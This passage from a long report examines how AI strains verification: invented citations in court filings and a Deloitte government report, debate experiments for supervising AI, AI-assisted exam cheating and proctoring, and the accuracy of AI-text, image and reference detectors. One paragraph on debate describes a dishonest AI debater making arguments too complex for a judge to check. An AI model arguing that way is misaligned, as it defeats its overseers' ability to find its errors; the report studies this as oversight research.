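In a more recent case in Washington state, the plaintiff's lawyer admitted helping to prepare expert reports with two AI tools, which had invented some of the citations. The experts apparently hadn't checked them, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). The judge excluded one report as inherently unreliable. This case is more worrying than Hancock's mistake because a court wants an expert's independent judgment, and the lawyer had written part of the report.

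The second well-known case had no opposing lawyers. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to review its system for enforcing the conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte's report included three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

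The department (DEWR) had published the report without noticing its errors. Chris Rudge, an academic, found them by checking the citations, according to BusinessNow.mt. Emails released by DEWR include a journalist's enquiry that passed on a welfare academic's concerns. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and disclosed in the new version that it had used GPT-4o. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

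Hancock and Deloitte appear to have been careless users rather than adversaries. The plaintiffs in Minnesota, who wanted to discredit Hancock's declaration, found its errors and told the judge before she relied on it. The Australian department had little reason to look for faults in a report it had ordered and paid for, so the public depended on an academic who happened to know the subject.

### Does an opposing advocate help?

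The main reply to the worry that AI could out-argue experts is that AI can argue against a weak proposal as well as for it. A judge who knows less than either side might still reach the right answer by watching them attack each other's claims. Courts have long relied on this idea, and AI researchers have tested it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. In their first test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit was in a picture by revealing a few pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

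Early tests with people were disappointing. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked readers hard questions about a text and gave them written arguments for two rival answers, followed by counter-arguments. The readers did no better than people who saw no arguments.

Debate worked better when the judges couldn't see the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge quotations from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. A comparison of human advocates with less skilled AI ones suggested that judges are more accurate when debaters are more skilled, but are misled more when a single adviser is more skilled. A grant panel is in the single-adviser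 position, because it receives only the applicant's case for each application.

Later studies used stronger models as debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that human judges reached 88% accuracy after an AI debate, compared with 60% with no help, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and covered more kinds of question. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned to a side at random. But it clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

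Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many already held strong views. Judges who saw two AI systems argue did about 10% better than those with one AI adviser. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics.

Opposition therefore seems to help most when both sides are about equally skilled and know something the judge doesn't, and the judge can trust what they quote. Grant panels meet these conditions only partly. Members can read the whole application, and its central claim is usually about an experiment that hasn't happened, so no quotation can settle it. The studies above also all used questions with known answers.

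AI could worsen another weakness of debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the opponent, though sure it contains a mistake, can't show the judge where. If AI persuades mainly by producing more claims than people can examine, a debate without length limits could have this problem on both sides.

Drug advisory committees are better placed than grant panels to resist AI-written arguments, since the agency's staff present their own analysis alongside the company's. A grant funder could do something similar by having AI write the strongest case against every application. This would cost little, but a convincing case could also get good research rejected, and nobody seems to have tested whether panels would choose better with it.

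### Can AI judge proposals instead?

If human reviewers are short of time and open to persuasion, a funder might ask AI to do the judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models agree with experts about AI safety research proposals. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one.

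The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so Fable 5 was only just better than guessing and the other models weren't clearly better than guessing.

The human figure overstates how reliably experts judge proposals, because the test kept only pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Before discussion or filtering, the experts agreed with each other 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues report that after discussing the proposals in pairs, the experts agreed with researchers outside their pair 49% of the time overall and 68% when they felt strongly confident. They felt that confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after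 discussion.

The researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts might well have agreed more if they'd had more time, but real panels are often just as rushed. When specialists agree this little about the merits, a modest gain in persuasiveness could decide which proposals win, even if no reviewer is badly fooled.

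Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions, like the experts', said not to focus on this. On 18 pairs written for the same question, removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points. A funder that relied on such a model might reward applicants for echoing its call for proposals.

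Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs written for different questions. But general progress may not be enough, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

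## Do licensing exams still show what a candidate can do?

Unlike a grant panel, which judges a proposal, a licensing exam judges a person. When a candidate passes, the public infers that they showed the skills the job requires without help, and can therefore practise. The inference fails if someone else sat the exam, if the candidate had help, or if the questions have little to do with the job.

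AI can undermine licensing exams in two ways. Candidates can have AI answer for them, so the mark reflects the AI's ability instead of theirs. Even when candidates are honest, the exam may test the wrong skills. If accountants now use AI to reconcile accounts, a candidate who does it by hand has shown a skill they may seldom need, and may still be unable to spot the AI's mistakes. Closer supervision can prevent cheating, but it can't make the exam test the right skills.

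### AI can pass the papers

GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reported that the same model beat the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam by more than 20 points on practice questions. Newer reasoning models can pass the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, a demanding qualification for investment professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. A candidate who can use a current model during a written exam probably doesn't need to know the subject to pass.

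A high score is weaker evidence of ability for an AI model than for a person, though. People who have learned enough law to pass the bar nearly always know to look a case up before citing it. ChatGPT invented the fake cases cited in *Mata* the same year GPT-4 passed the bar exam. These scores therefore don't show that AI can do a lawyer's or a doctor's job, but they do mean that a good written answer is weak evidence of a candidate's ability unless someone watched the candidate write it.

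### Exams with little or no supervision

Professionals cheated in loosely supervised exams before chatbots. In 2022 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million over claims that its auditors had cheated on accounting exams and that the firm later misled investigators, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. Employers want their staff to pass, so they have little reason to look hard for cheating.

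AI makes this kind of cheating easier to do and harder to detect in the finished script. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI in five psychology modules at a British university. The markers missed 94% of them, and the AI answers scored on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The exams were unsupervised, so the markers had only the text to go on.

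A class at Brown University shows how far results can fall when supervision returns. After a shooting on campus, the economist Roberto Serrano let his students take a midterm at home, on the understanding that they would consult nothing. Of the 86 students, 40 scored a perfect 100, and the average was 96, compared with a usual 65 to 80, according to Fortune (2026). On the supervised final, the average was 48. Of the 59 students who took it, 19 failed, and three who had scored 100 on the midterm got zero, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*.

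The fall in marks can't show how many people cheated, because the final may have been harder and 27 students took only the midterm. But it's hard to think of an innocent reason for someone to go from 100 to zero.

Professional bodies that test people at home supervise them, usually by webcam and often with software that flags odd behaviour. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans et al., 2021) reports the best-known controlled test of such software, in which 30 computing students took an exam and six of them were asked to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. Six is a small sample, and software that catches a third of cheats would still miss all six about 9% of the time. These students also knew more about computers than most candidates do. But the test took place before ChatGPT existed, and a candidate today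 needs much less skill to get good answers from a hidden device.

### ACCA's return to exam halls

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) is the world's largest accountancy body, with nearly 260,000 members and more than 500,000 students. It introduced remote exams so that students could keep qualifying during pandemic lockdowns, and continued to offer them afterwards.

In late 2025, ACCA decided to withdraw most of its remote exams. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that this was a tipping point and that she saw "the sophistication of [cheating] systems outpacing what can be put in" as safeguards. One student told the newspaper about a friend who had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

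ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* sets out separate terms for on-demand and fixed-session exams. Students pay for on-demand exams in advance with tokens. ACCA stopped selling tokens for remote on-demand exams on 4 November 2025, but students who already had them could use them until they expired. Since March 2026, students have had to sit fixed-session exams in a centre.

ACCA still lets students test remotely if their country has no exam centre. It has centres in more than 90 countries, and cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they booked. One qualification, a diploma in sustainability, also stays remote everywhere. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, lists medical needs as a further exception, but ACCA's terms offer students with medical needs extra support inside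 its centres instead.

ACCA doesn't appear to have published misconduct figures from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether cheating fell. Pass rates are a poor substitute for those figures. In March 2026, the first session after ACCA withdrew the remote option in most countries, the pass rate for Performance Management was 45%, its highest since 2010, while the rate for Audit and Assurance fell to 43%, its lowest since December 2023, according to PQ Magazine's *The ACCA March pass rates are in* (2026). PQ Magazine's *ACCA June exam pass rates are in* (2026) reports that in June, Performance Management fell to 41% and Audit and Assurance rose to 47%.

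Even a serious cheating problem might not be visible in these figures, because the vast majority of candidates were already testing in centres. Suppose 10% of candidates used to test remotely and a fifth of those passed only by cheating. Moving them all into centres would lower the overall pass rate by two percentage points, half the change in either paper's pass rate between March and June.

Students did not leave in large numbers either. ACCA (2026) reports 119,662 entrants in June 2026, 7% more than the 111,639 a year earlier (FE News, *Pass rates announced for June 2025 ACCA exam sitting*, 2025). Growth elsewhere could still hide some students who dropped out because they couldn't travel.

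### Who else has dropped remote exams?

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT entrance test for American law schools, moved almost all candidates back to test centres in August 2026. The LSAT isn't a licensing exam, but LSAC has published a more informative figure than ACCA has. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* reports that remote candidates made up about 40% of all candidates but more than half of those whose scores LSAC held for checking. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as someone in a centre to have a score held. A hold isn't a finding of guilt, and remote sessions may lead to more holds just because more goes wrong with them.

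AI also may not have been the main reason for LSAC's decision. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, the change followed a scandal over services in mainland China that helped people cheat on the remote test. According to FindLaw, these services reportedly used software that bypassed security so that another person could take the test for candidates, including some in Canada and the United States. Krinsky's announcement gives security and technical problems as reasons and doesn't mention AI. LSAC's decision is good evidence that remote supervision was failing, but weaker evidence that AI caused the failure.

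Other professional bodies have responded less drastically. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows some online exams, though it says reports of cheating are rising. Britain's Association of Taxation Technicians has kept online exams but explicitly bans AI tools and requires webcam monitoring, and its penalties include disqualification. A ban makes it easier to punish cheats who are caught, but probably does little to catch more of them. In the United States, the new bar exam is designed to be taken in person, according to *Is Remote Testing Ending?* by the admissions site GradPilot.

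The British government, by contrast, plans to replace in-person English tests for visa applicants with a remote one, under a contract worth an estimated £816 million. IELTS, the largest English testing service, withdrew from the bidding in March 2026, saying that the plan relied on unproven technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026). Cambridge English, one of the organisations behind IELTS, then warned in a report about impersonation, deepfakes and hidden devices. It concluded that remote tests were not ready for visa decisions, according to Times Higher Education's *Remote English language testing ‘not yet fit for purpose’* (2026).

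IELTS gave up its chance at a very large contract, which makes its warning more credible. But IELTS also earns money from the in-person tests that the new test would replace. The MP Blake Stephenson makes a similar case in *Britain should not gamble its borders on at home English tests* (2026) and says that immigration authorities in Australia and Canada have rejected fully remote English tests.

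Mike Tapp, the minister responsible, told Parliament that both kinds of exam have strengths and limits. In *English Language* (2026), he wrote that a test centre reduces certain risks, while digital security can verify identity, monitor candidates live and leave a record for later checks. In a second answer, he said bidders will have to show that they can deal with AI tools and wearable devices. According to Prepex, a test-preparation site, the government had not named a supplier by 26 November 2026 and was examining how bidders would confirm who was taking the test.

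### What a test centre can't stop

In a test centre, staff can compare a candidate's face with an identity document, keep phones out of the room and see the whole desk. The candidate also uses a computer that someone else controls. These measures prevent the simplest forms of substitution, such as consulting a second screen or letting someone elsewhere take over the test. Krinsky still calls in-centre testing "not a panacea", and several kinds of cheating get past it.

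Impersonation is an old way to cheat on exams. VICTVS's *ACCA's ban on remote exams* (2026) reports that police in Japan arrested a student who was trying to enter an English test as someone else while hiding a microphone and other connected equipment. VICTVS sells exam security, so it benefits from worry about both test centres and remote exams, but the arrest shows that the risk is real. Staff or police stopped him at the door, which is much harder to do through a webcam.

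Identity checks can also fail by rejecting honest candidates. In 2014 a BBC documentary exposed cheating at British test centres in an English exam for visa applicants. A committee of MPs later concluded that the Home Office had rushed to accuse international students without checking whether the evidence against them was reliable, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office slammed over 'staggering' rush to accuse international students of cheating*. An exam body that tightens security after a scandal can easily replace false acceptances with false rejections, and in this case students who were wrongly accused could lose their right to stay in the country.

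A test centre cannot stop a candidate who has memorised the answers to leaked questions, because that candidate needs no device. AI makes a leak more useful, since someone who obtains the questions no longer needs an expert to answer them. Exam bodies can limit the damage by using many versions of an exam, but this requires them to write more questions and make sure every version is equally difficult.

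Regulators currently worry most about wearable devices. The best figures come from school exams in England, where the most common kind of student cheating already involved devices (The News International, *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, 2026). Ian Bauckham, head of the exams regulator Ofqual, wrote to exam organisations about AI and wearables in November 2026 (*Letter to awarding organisations about misuse of AI and wearable technology*). Ofqual has told exam boards to train invigilators before the summer 2027 exams (Tes, *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech*, 2026).

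An assessment expert goes further in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), warning that wearable AI has dealt exams a death blow and that bans won't help. That seems premature for professional exams. Invigilators at a test centre can inspect what candidates are wearing, and a licensing body can check more thoroughly than a school with hundreds of teenagers in a hall. But the devices will get smaller, and a centre whose staff don't know what to look for offers little more protection than a webcam.

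Supervising candidates also does not stop dishonest officials. In November 2026 Arkansas prosecutors charged the former head of the office that runs the state's bar exam with 65 counts of tampering with public records. She allegedly moved points from some candidates to others between 2020 and 2025, lifting several over the pass mark of 270, according to Law School Academic Support Blog's *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (2026). The changes may also have failed at least one candidate who had passed. No court has tested the charges yet, but if they are true, an insider with access to the records gave out passes for five years without needing AI.

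### Distance and disability

Test centres are hardest on people who live far from one or can't easily take a test in one. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 93% of candidates who took the November 2025 test in the United States lived within an hour of a centre and 99.7% within three hours. Anyone more than 180 miles or three hours away can ask to test remotely. LSAC judges that travel within this limit is not overly burdensome, but someone who lives just inside it faces nearly six hours of driving on the day of the test or a night in a hotel.

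LSAC also aims to provide up to 20% more seats than it had candidates the year before. For August 2026 that meant more than 32,000 seats, compared with 26,559 candidates in August 2025. Without the extra seats, many of the 39% who used to test remotely might have had to travel further for one.

Remote exams suit some disabled candidates better. A candidate who needs a person to read the questions aloud would disturb everyone else in a shared room, so LSAC has them test remotely. ACCA promises adjustments inside its centres, but these won't help someone whose condition makes it difficult to travel there. Students who opposed ACCA's decision mentioned medical conditions and long journeys, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

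Remote exams aren't fair to everyone either. The Cambridge English report warned that AI monitoring could be biased against some demographic groups, and that online tests favour people used to computers. Candidates wrongly flagged for cheating at home can also find it hard to clear themselves, since nobody else was in the room.

Wallace Dalrymple of the testing company PSI argues in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* (2026) that several layers of security can let candidates choose between remote and in-person exams without weakening trust in results. PSI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. This looks more realistic for a few exceptions than for everyone, because live human supervision is easier to do well for a few hundred people than for 10,000. LSAC's remaining remote candidates get stricter checks and a live human supervisor. Requests for exceptions also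 need checking, since anyone determined to cheat now has a reason to seek one. GradPilot suggests supervised digital tests much closer to where people live, which would reduce travel but require many more rooms and invigilators.

### Should candidates be allowed to use AI?

ACCA has made it harder to use AI in its exams, but it is also adding more AI and data science to a redesigned qualification due in 2027. The new qualification will include exercises that simulate problems as they unfold at work. Brand said that AI had fundamentally changed the skills accountants need.

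People who want exams to forbid AI can point to the lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. A professional who relies on AI has to know when it is wrong, and an unaided exam can test the knowledge this requires. Professionals also need that knowledge when the software is unavailable or a client needs an answer during a meeting. On this view, a task can be worth testing even if AI can do it, just as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators.

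The opposing view is that an exam without AI tests people for a job that no longer exists. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a university provost argues that going analogue is a poor test of students' skills. The argument also applies to licensing, but with less force, because patients and clients rely on a licence holder immediately, whereas a university can give a student another chance to show what they have learned. Long before AI could pass the bar exam, critics were questioning whether it measures legal competence, so returning to in-person paper exams wouldn't by itself make them valid.

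If an exam allows AI and every candidate submits roughly the same good answer, the marks stop distinguishing strong candidates from weak ones, as happened with application letters on Freelancer.com. The task has to depend on something the candidate adds. An auditing exam could, for example, supply an AI-drafted memo with known errors and ask the candidate to find and correct them. It would still need supervision, because a candidate could use a second AI to look for the errors. Everyone would also need the same approved system, or those who could pay for a stronger one would have an advantage.

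Oral exams avoid part of this problem. An examiner can ask why a candidate chose a treatment, then change a fact and see whether the answer changes sensibly. A hidden device is less useful when the candidate has to reply at once. But an oral exam over video brings back the risk of impersonation, as the deepfaked call to the finance employee in Hong Kong shows. Examiners also differ in how strictly they mark, and a candidate's accent or confidence may influence the marks they give.

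Examiner time is the larger obstacle. ACCA students completed 136,544 exams in June 2026. Interviewing each candidate for 20 minutes with a single examiner would take about 45,500 hours for that session. Interviewing a random 5% would take about 2,300 hours, but even if the interviews exposed nine in ten of the cheats selected, they would catch only 4.5% of all cheats. If cheating takes almost no money or effort, that risk deters people on average only if the penalty is about 21 times what they gain by passing. Losing a career might be that severe a penalty for someone already qualified, but probably not for a student who can start again in another profession.

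Supervised practical exams suit some occupations better than others. A nurse can't use a chatbot to insert a line into a training dummy, and the exam closely resembles the job. Accountants and lawyers do much of their work on a screen, where AI can do a growing share of it. For these professions, a sensible exam would probably have a supervised part without AI, to check that candidates know enough to notice errors, and another with an approved AI system, to check that they notice its errors in practice. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who pass such an exam make fewer mistakes at work.

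## How far do detection tools and automated checks help?

Examiners can watch a candidate work, but judges, journal editors and auditors usually see only the finished item. Many of them now run software on it first. AI detectors estimate whether AI made the item. Content checks test whether its contents are true, for example by looking up a cited case or adding up a column of figures. Pattern screens compare many submissions for suspicious similarities, such as the same photograph in two unrelated papers.

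### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are fabricated. A tool catches 90% of the fakes and also flags 1% of the honest submissions. It flags 180 fakes and 98 honest submissions, so about a third of the flagged submissions are honest.

This gets worse as fakes become rarer. The table shows what share of flagged submissions would be honest, for tools that each catch 90% of fakes.

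| Share of submissions that are fake | Tool wrongly flags 0.1% | Tool wrongly flags 1% | Tool wrongly flags 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 35% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Fakes can be much rarer than that. In Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, only about one reference in 24,000 was invented. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references would have raised about 971,000 false alarms, or 240 for every fake. According to Retraction Watch, Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with untidy formatting.

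A false alarm does little harm if a person can clear it in a minute, but a lot if the journal rejects the paper automatically.

### Can software tell whether AI wrote a text?

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 passages that bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. Even with no flags in 495 passages, the true rate could be about 0.6%, which would mean 59 innocent authors flagged in the example above. But *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a larger test in which Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

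Free detectors are often much worse than commercial ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that an open-source detector wrongly flagged roughly 30% to 78% of human writing, depending on the test. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found one that flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. An institution that can't afford a commercial tool, or works in a language that few tools cover, may end up using a detector like these.

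False alarms also depend on which verdicts an institution counts and how it defines AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when GPTZero judged essays from before ChatGPT, but the rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram had a high false-positive rate under definitions of AI text that don't depend on where the text came from. An institution therefore has to decide which uses of AI it forbids before it can know how accurate a detector is for its purposes.

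Detectors are less dependable at catching AI text, especially from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a leading science journal. They trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were judging typically caught 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by the first GPT-5 model and 3.8% of those by the newest model in the study. They failed where a new generation's vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models, so a single release can defeat a detector that has worked well for years.

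An institution could try to detect text from every model, but it may then flag more human writing or still miss some AI text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, they caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram has since retired the version they tested, so its current tool may do better.

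NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one track in 2026 and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the track's submissions. If Pangram's false-alarm rate on abstracts also holds for these papers, probably no more than one of the 178 was wrongly flagged. But authors who used a model that Pangram recognises poorly would have gone undetected, so rejection may have depended partly on which AI people used.

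### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classed more than half of these essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Turnitin has an interest in that answer because it sells a detector, but both findings could be right, since essays for language tests are usually short.

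Native and non-native writers are hard to compare because they often write about different things. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by running 13 public detectors on the same documents before and after professional editing. The 135,389 documents were by non-native speakers and came from an editing company where one of the researchers works. On documents from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised one detector's rate from 20% to 27% and cut another's from 17% to 8%.

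The content and author stayed the same, so these detectors were partly reacting to style. The study included no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure how large the bias is. It also didn't include the three commercial tools that Epoch AI tested, which may be fairer. But a detector with a very low average false-positive rate can still have a much higher rate for a small group, and an institution that accepts work from around the world needs to test for that difference.

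### Images, recordings and video

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The best of the five commercial services caught 99% of the fakes but also flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Three other commercial services flagged no real images but missed about 65% to 75% of the fakes. A tool that called every image fake would have been right 79% of the time on this set, so a vendor's accuracy figure means little unless it comes with the number of false alarms.

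NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tried five detectors on 15 authentic images. Hive and Sightengine flagged none as fake, and the other three flagged one, three and six. Hive and Sightengine also flagged no real images in Deshmukh's test, but they were among the services that missed most of the fakes. They seem to avoid false alarms largely by flagging very little. Both tests had too few real images to measure false alarms precisely.

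*These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (The New York Times, 2026) found a similar pattern. The detectors did better on real images than on fakes, and most missed AI alterations to real photographs. This weakness is serious for courts and auditors because changing one detail can change what a photograph proves.

Audio detectors do better than human listeners on average. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports 94.5% accuracy for one detector, more than 20 percentage points above human listeners, but only about 84% on two newer kinds of voice generator. Video detectors also struggle with unfamiliar generators. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), detectors trained on one generator did substantially worse on seven others, even though the mix of people in the videos stayed the same. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system tested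 reached 90% accuracy on a 2024 collection of fakes that had circulated online.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) points out that correctly detecting a fake caller prevents nothing if the victim has already sent the money or ignores the warning. It describes an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed because the target asked something only the real executive would know.

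### AI-made doesn't mean false

Even a perfect AI detector would be a poor test of honesty. Suppose AI wrote 80% of the 200 fabricated submissions in the earlier example, and also 20% of the 9,800 honest ones. A perfect detector would flag 160 fakes and 1,960 honest submissions. More than nine in ten flagged submissions would be honest, and 40 fakes would pass because people wrote them.

Honest authors often use AI to improve their English. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment with human-written letters to a medical journal. Before ChatGPT polished the letters, 97% to 100% passed as human. Afterward, 75% to 85% were flagged as AI-generated. AI-written text can also report real research, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, where every AI-written abstract described a real published study.

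False material can also come from people. Charlotin's database includes *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, an American insurance case in which a lawyer's filing cited authorities that didn't exist. The judge didn't believe the lawyer's first explanation of typing errors and poor eyesight, but later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the mistakes. The citations were misleading whatever their source, and the court still imposed a fine and costs.

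*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out that AI detectors also give a score without evidence that anyone can check. An author accused of using AI may have no way to disprove it, while one accused of inventing a reference can produce the cited paper.

Whether AI made something matters more when someone presents a recording as real footage, since a wholly synthetic recording can't be what they claim. It also matters in an exam, where the work has to be the candidate's own.

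### What reference checkers catch

Automatic reference checks have already led major conferences to reject many papers. ICLR (2026) checked the references in its submissions against several databases and the web. The software had a "significant false positive rate" and flagged, for example, real cited works whose foreign titles had been translated into English. ICLR therefore rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had looked at it. It rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without peer review, some of them for invented references.

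ACL ran its check later, on papers its reviewers had already accepted for 2026. It found more than 100 with references that didn't exist, had experts confirm each one, and rejected the papers. This was a clear success for automated checking, because expert reviewers had missed these references.

Flagged citations need human review because a paper has many references and each can cause a false alarm. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero says its reference checker is more than 99% accurate, but its staff still reviewed every citation it flagged at NeurIPS. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, a paper with 40 genuine references has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. If it wrongly flags 4%, the chance is about 80%.

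*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers, 12 of them language models working from memory, on real and invented references. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real references. If 2% of references were fake, only about one in six flags from the best checker would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the worst.

With database search, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the fakes, up from 84% without it, but wrongly flagged 48% of genuine references. It tended to treat a paper as invented if any one database lacked it, and every database has gaps. Kim and colleagues built a two-stage system in which ordinary software settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a model. It caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine references. They developed the software alongside the test, so the system would probably do somewhat worse on other references.

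As with court citations, these checks don't show whether a real source supports the author's claim.

### What would invented data pass?

A careful fabricator would cite real papers, so a check would have to find something wrong with the results. Some tools look for impossible numbers. For example, if 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. Other tools recalculate a paper's statistics or test whether the groups in a medical trial look randomly assigned. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that one analysis of 5,087 trials flagged about 1.6% of those that journals had not retracted. The analysis also singled out three researchers who had already had several trials retracted.

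Mo and colleagues say these number checks will miss a fabricator who invents plausible patients and does the sums correctly. A paper with real references, fluent prose and convincing invented data would therefore pass the reference check and most of the statistical ones.

Editors find more problems when they can see the raw data. In a 2021 audit, editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient records behind 153 trials and concluded that 44% contained false data, including 26% with fabricated data. Those figures come from one journal and may not be typical.

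Simple checks on how a trial was run can also help. Researchers reviewing the evidence on ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment checked whether each trial was registered in advance, had ethics approval and reported plausible results. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, and the rest showed no clear reduction in deaths. People did these checks, but software could do parts of them, such as comparing a trial's registered plan with the published paper.

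### Patterns across many submissions

Screening for patterns can expose fakes that look convincing one at a time. Elisabeth Bik and colleagues examined more than 20,000 biomedical papers by eye and found improperly duplicated images in about 4%. At least half of these looked deliberate. A separate check of one journal led to 41 corrections and five retractions. Software such as ImageTwin and Proofig can now look for copied figures across millions of papers, even if they have been flipped or rotated.

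Publishers also screen text for signs of paper mills. Mo and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 400,000 papers from the past two decades closely resemble known paper-mill products. Resemblance isn't proof, because honest papers in a narrow field can also be alike. Springer Nature's tool Geppetto looks for AI-generated nonsense, another sign of a mill, but current models write fluent text with little nonsense to detect.

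AI weakens image screening in a similar way, because a newly generated image needn't copy an earlier one that duplication software could match it with. A paper mill still has to produce in bulk, so it may leave other traces, such as recurring authors, editors or study designs. Someone who fabricates a single paper leaves no such pattern. Software that finds odd data by comparing hospitals also doesn't work on medical trials with only one hospital.

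Screens that use an author's institution or past associates can also be unfair. Mo and colleagues warn that such signals may damage innocent people's reputations, and that the penalties already fall mostly on certain countries. They want institutions to use the results to choose what a person examines first, not to reach a verdict.

### Does AI checking restore the balance?

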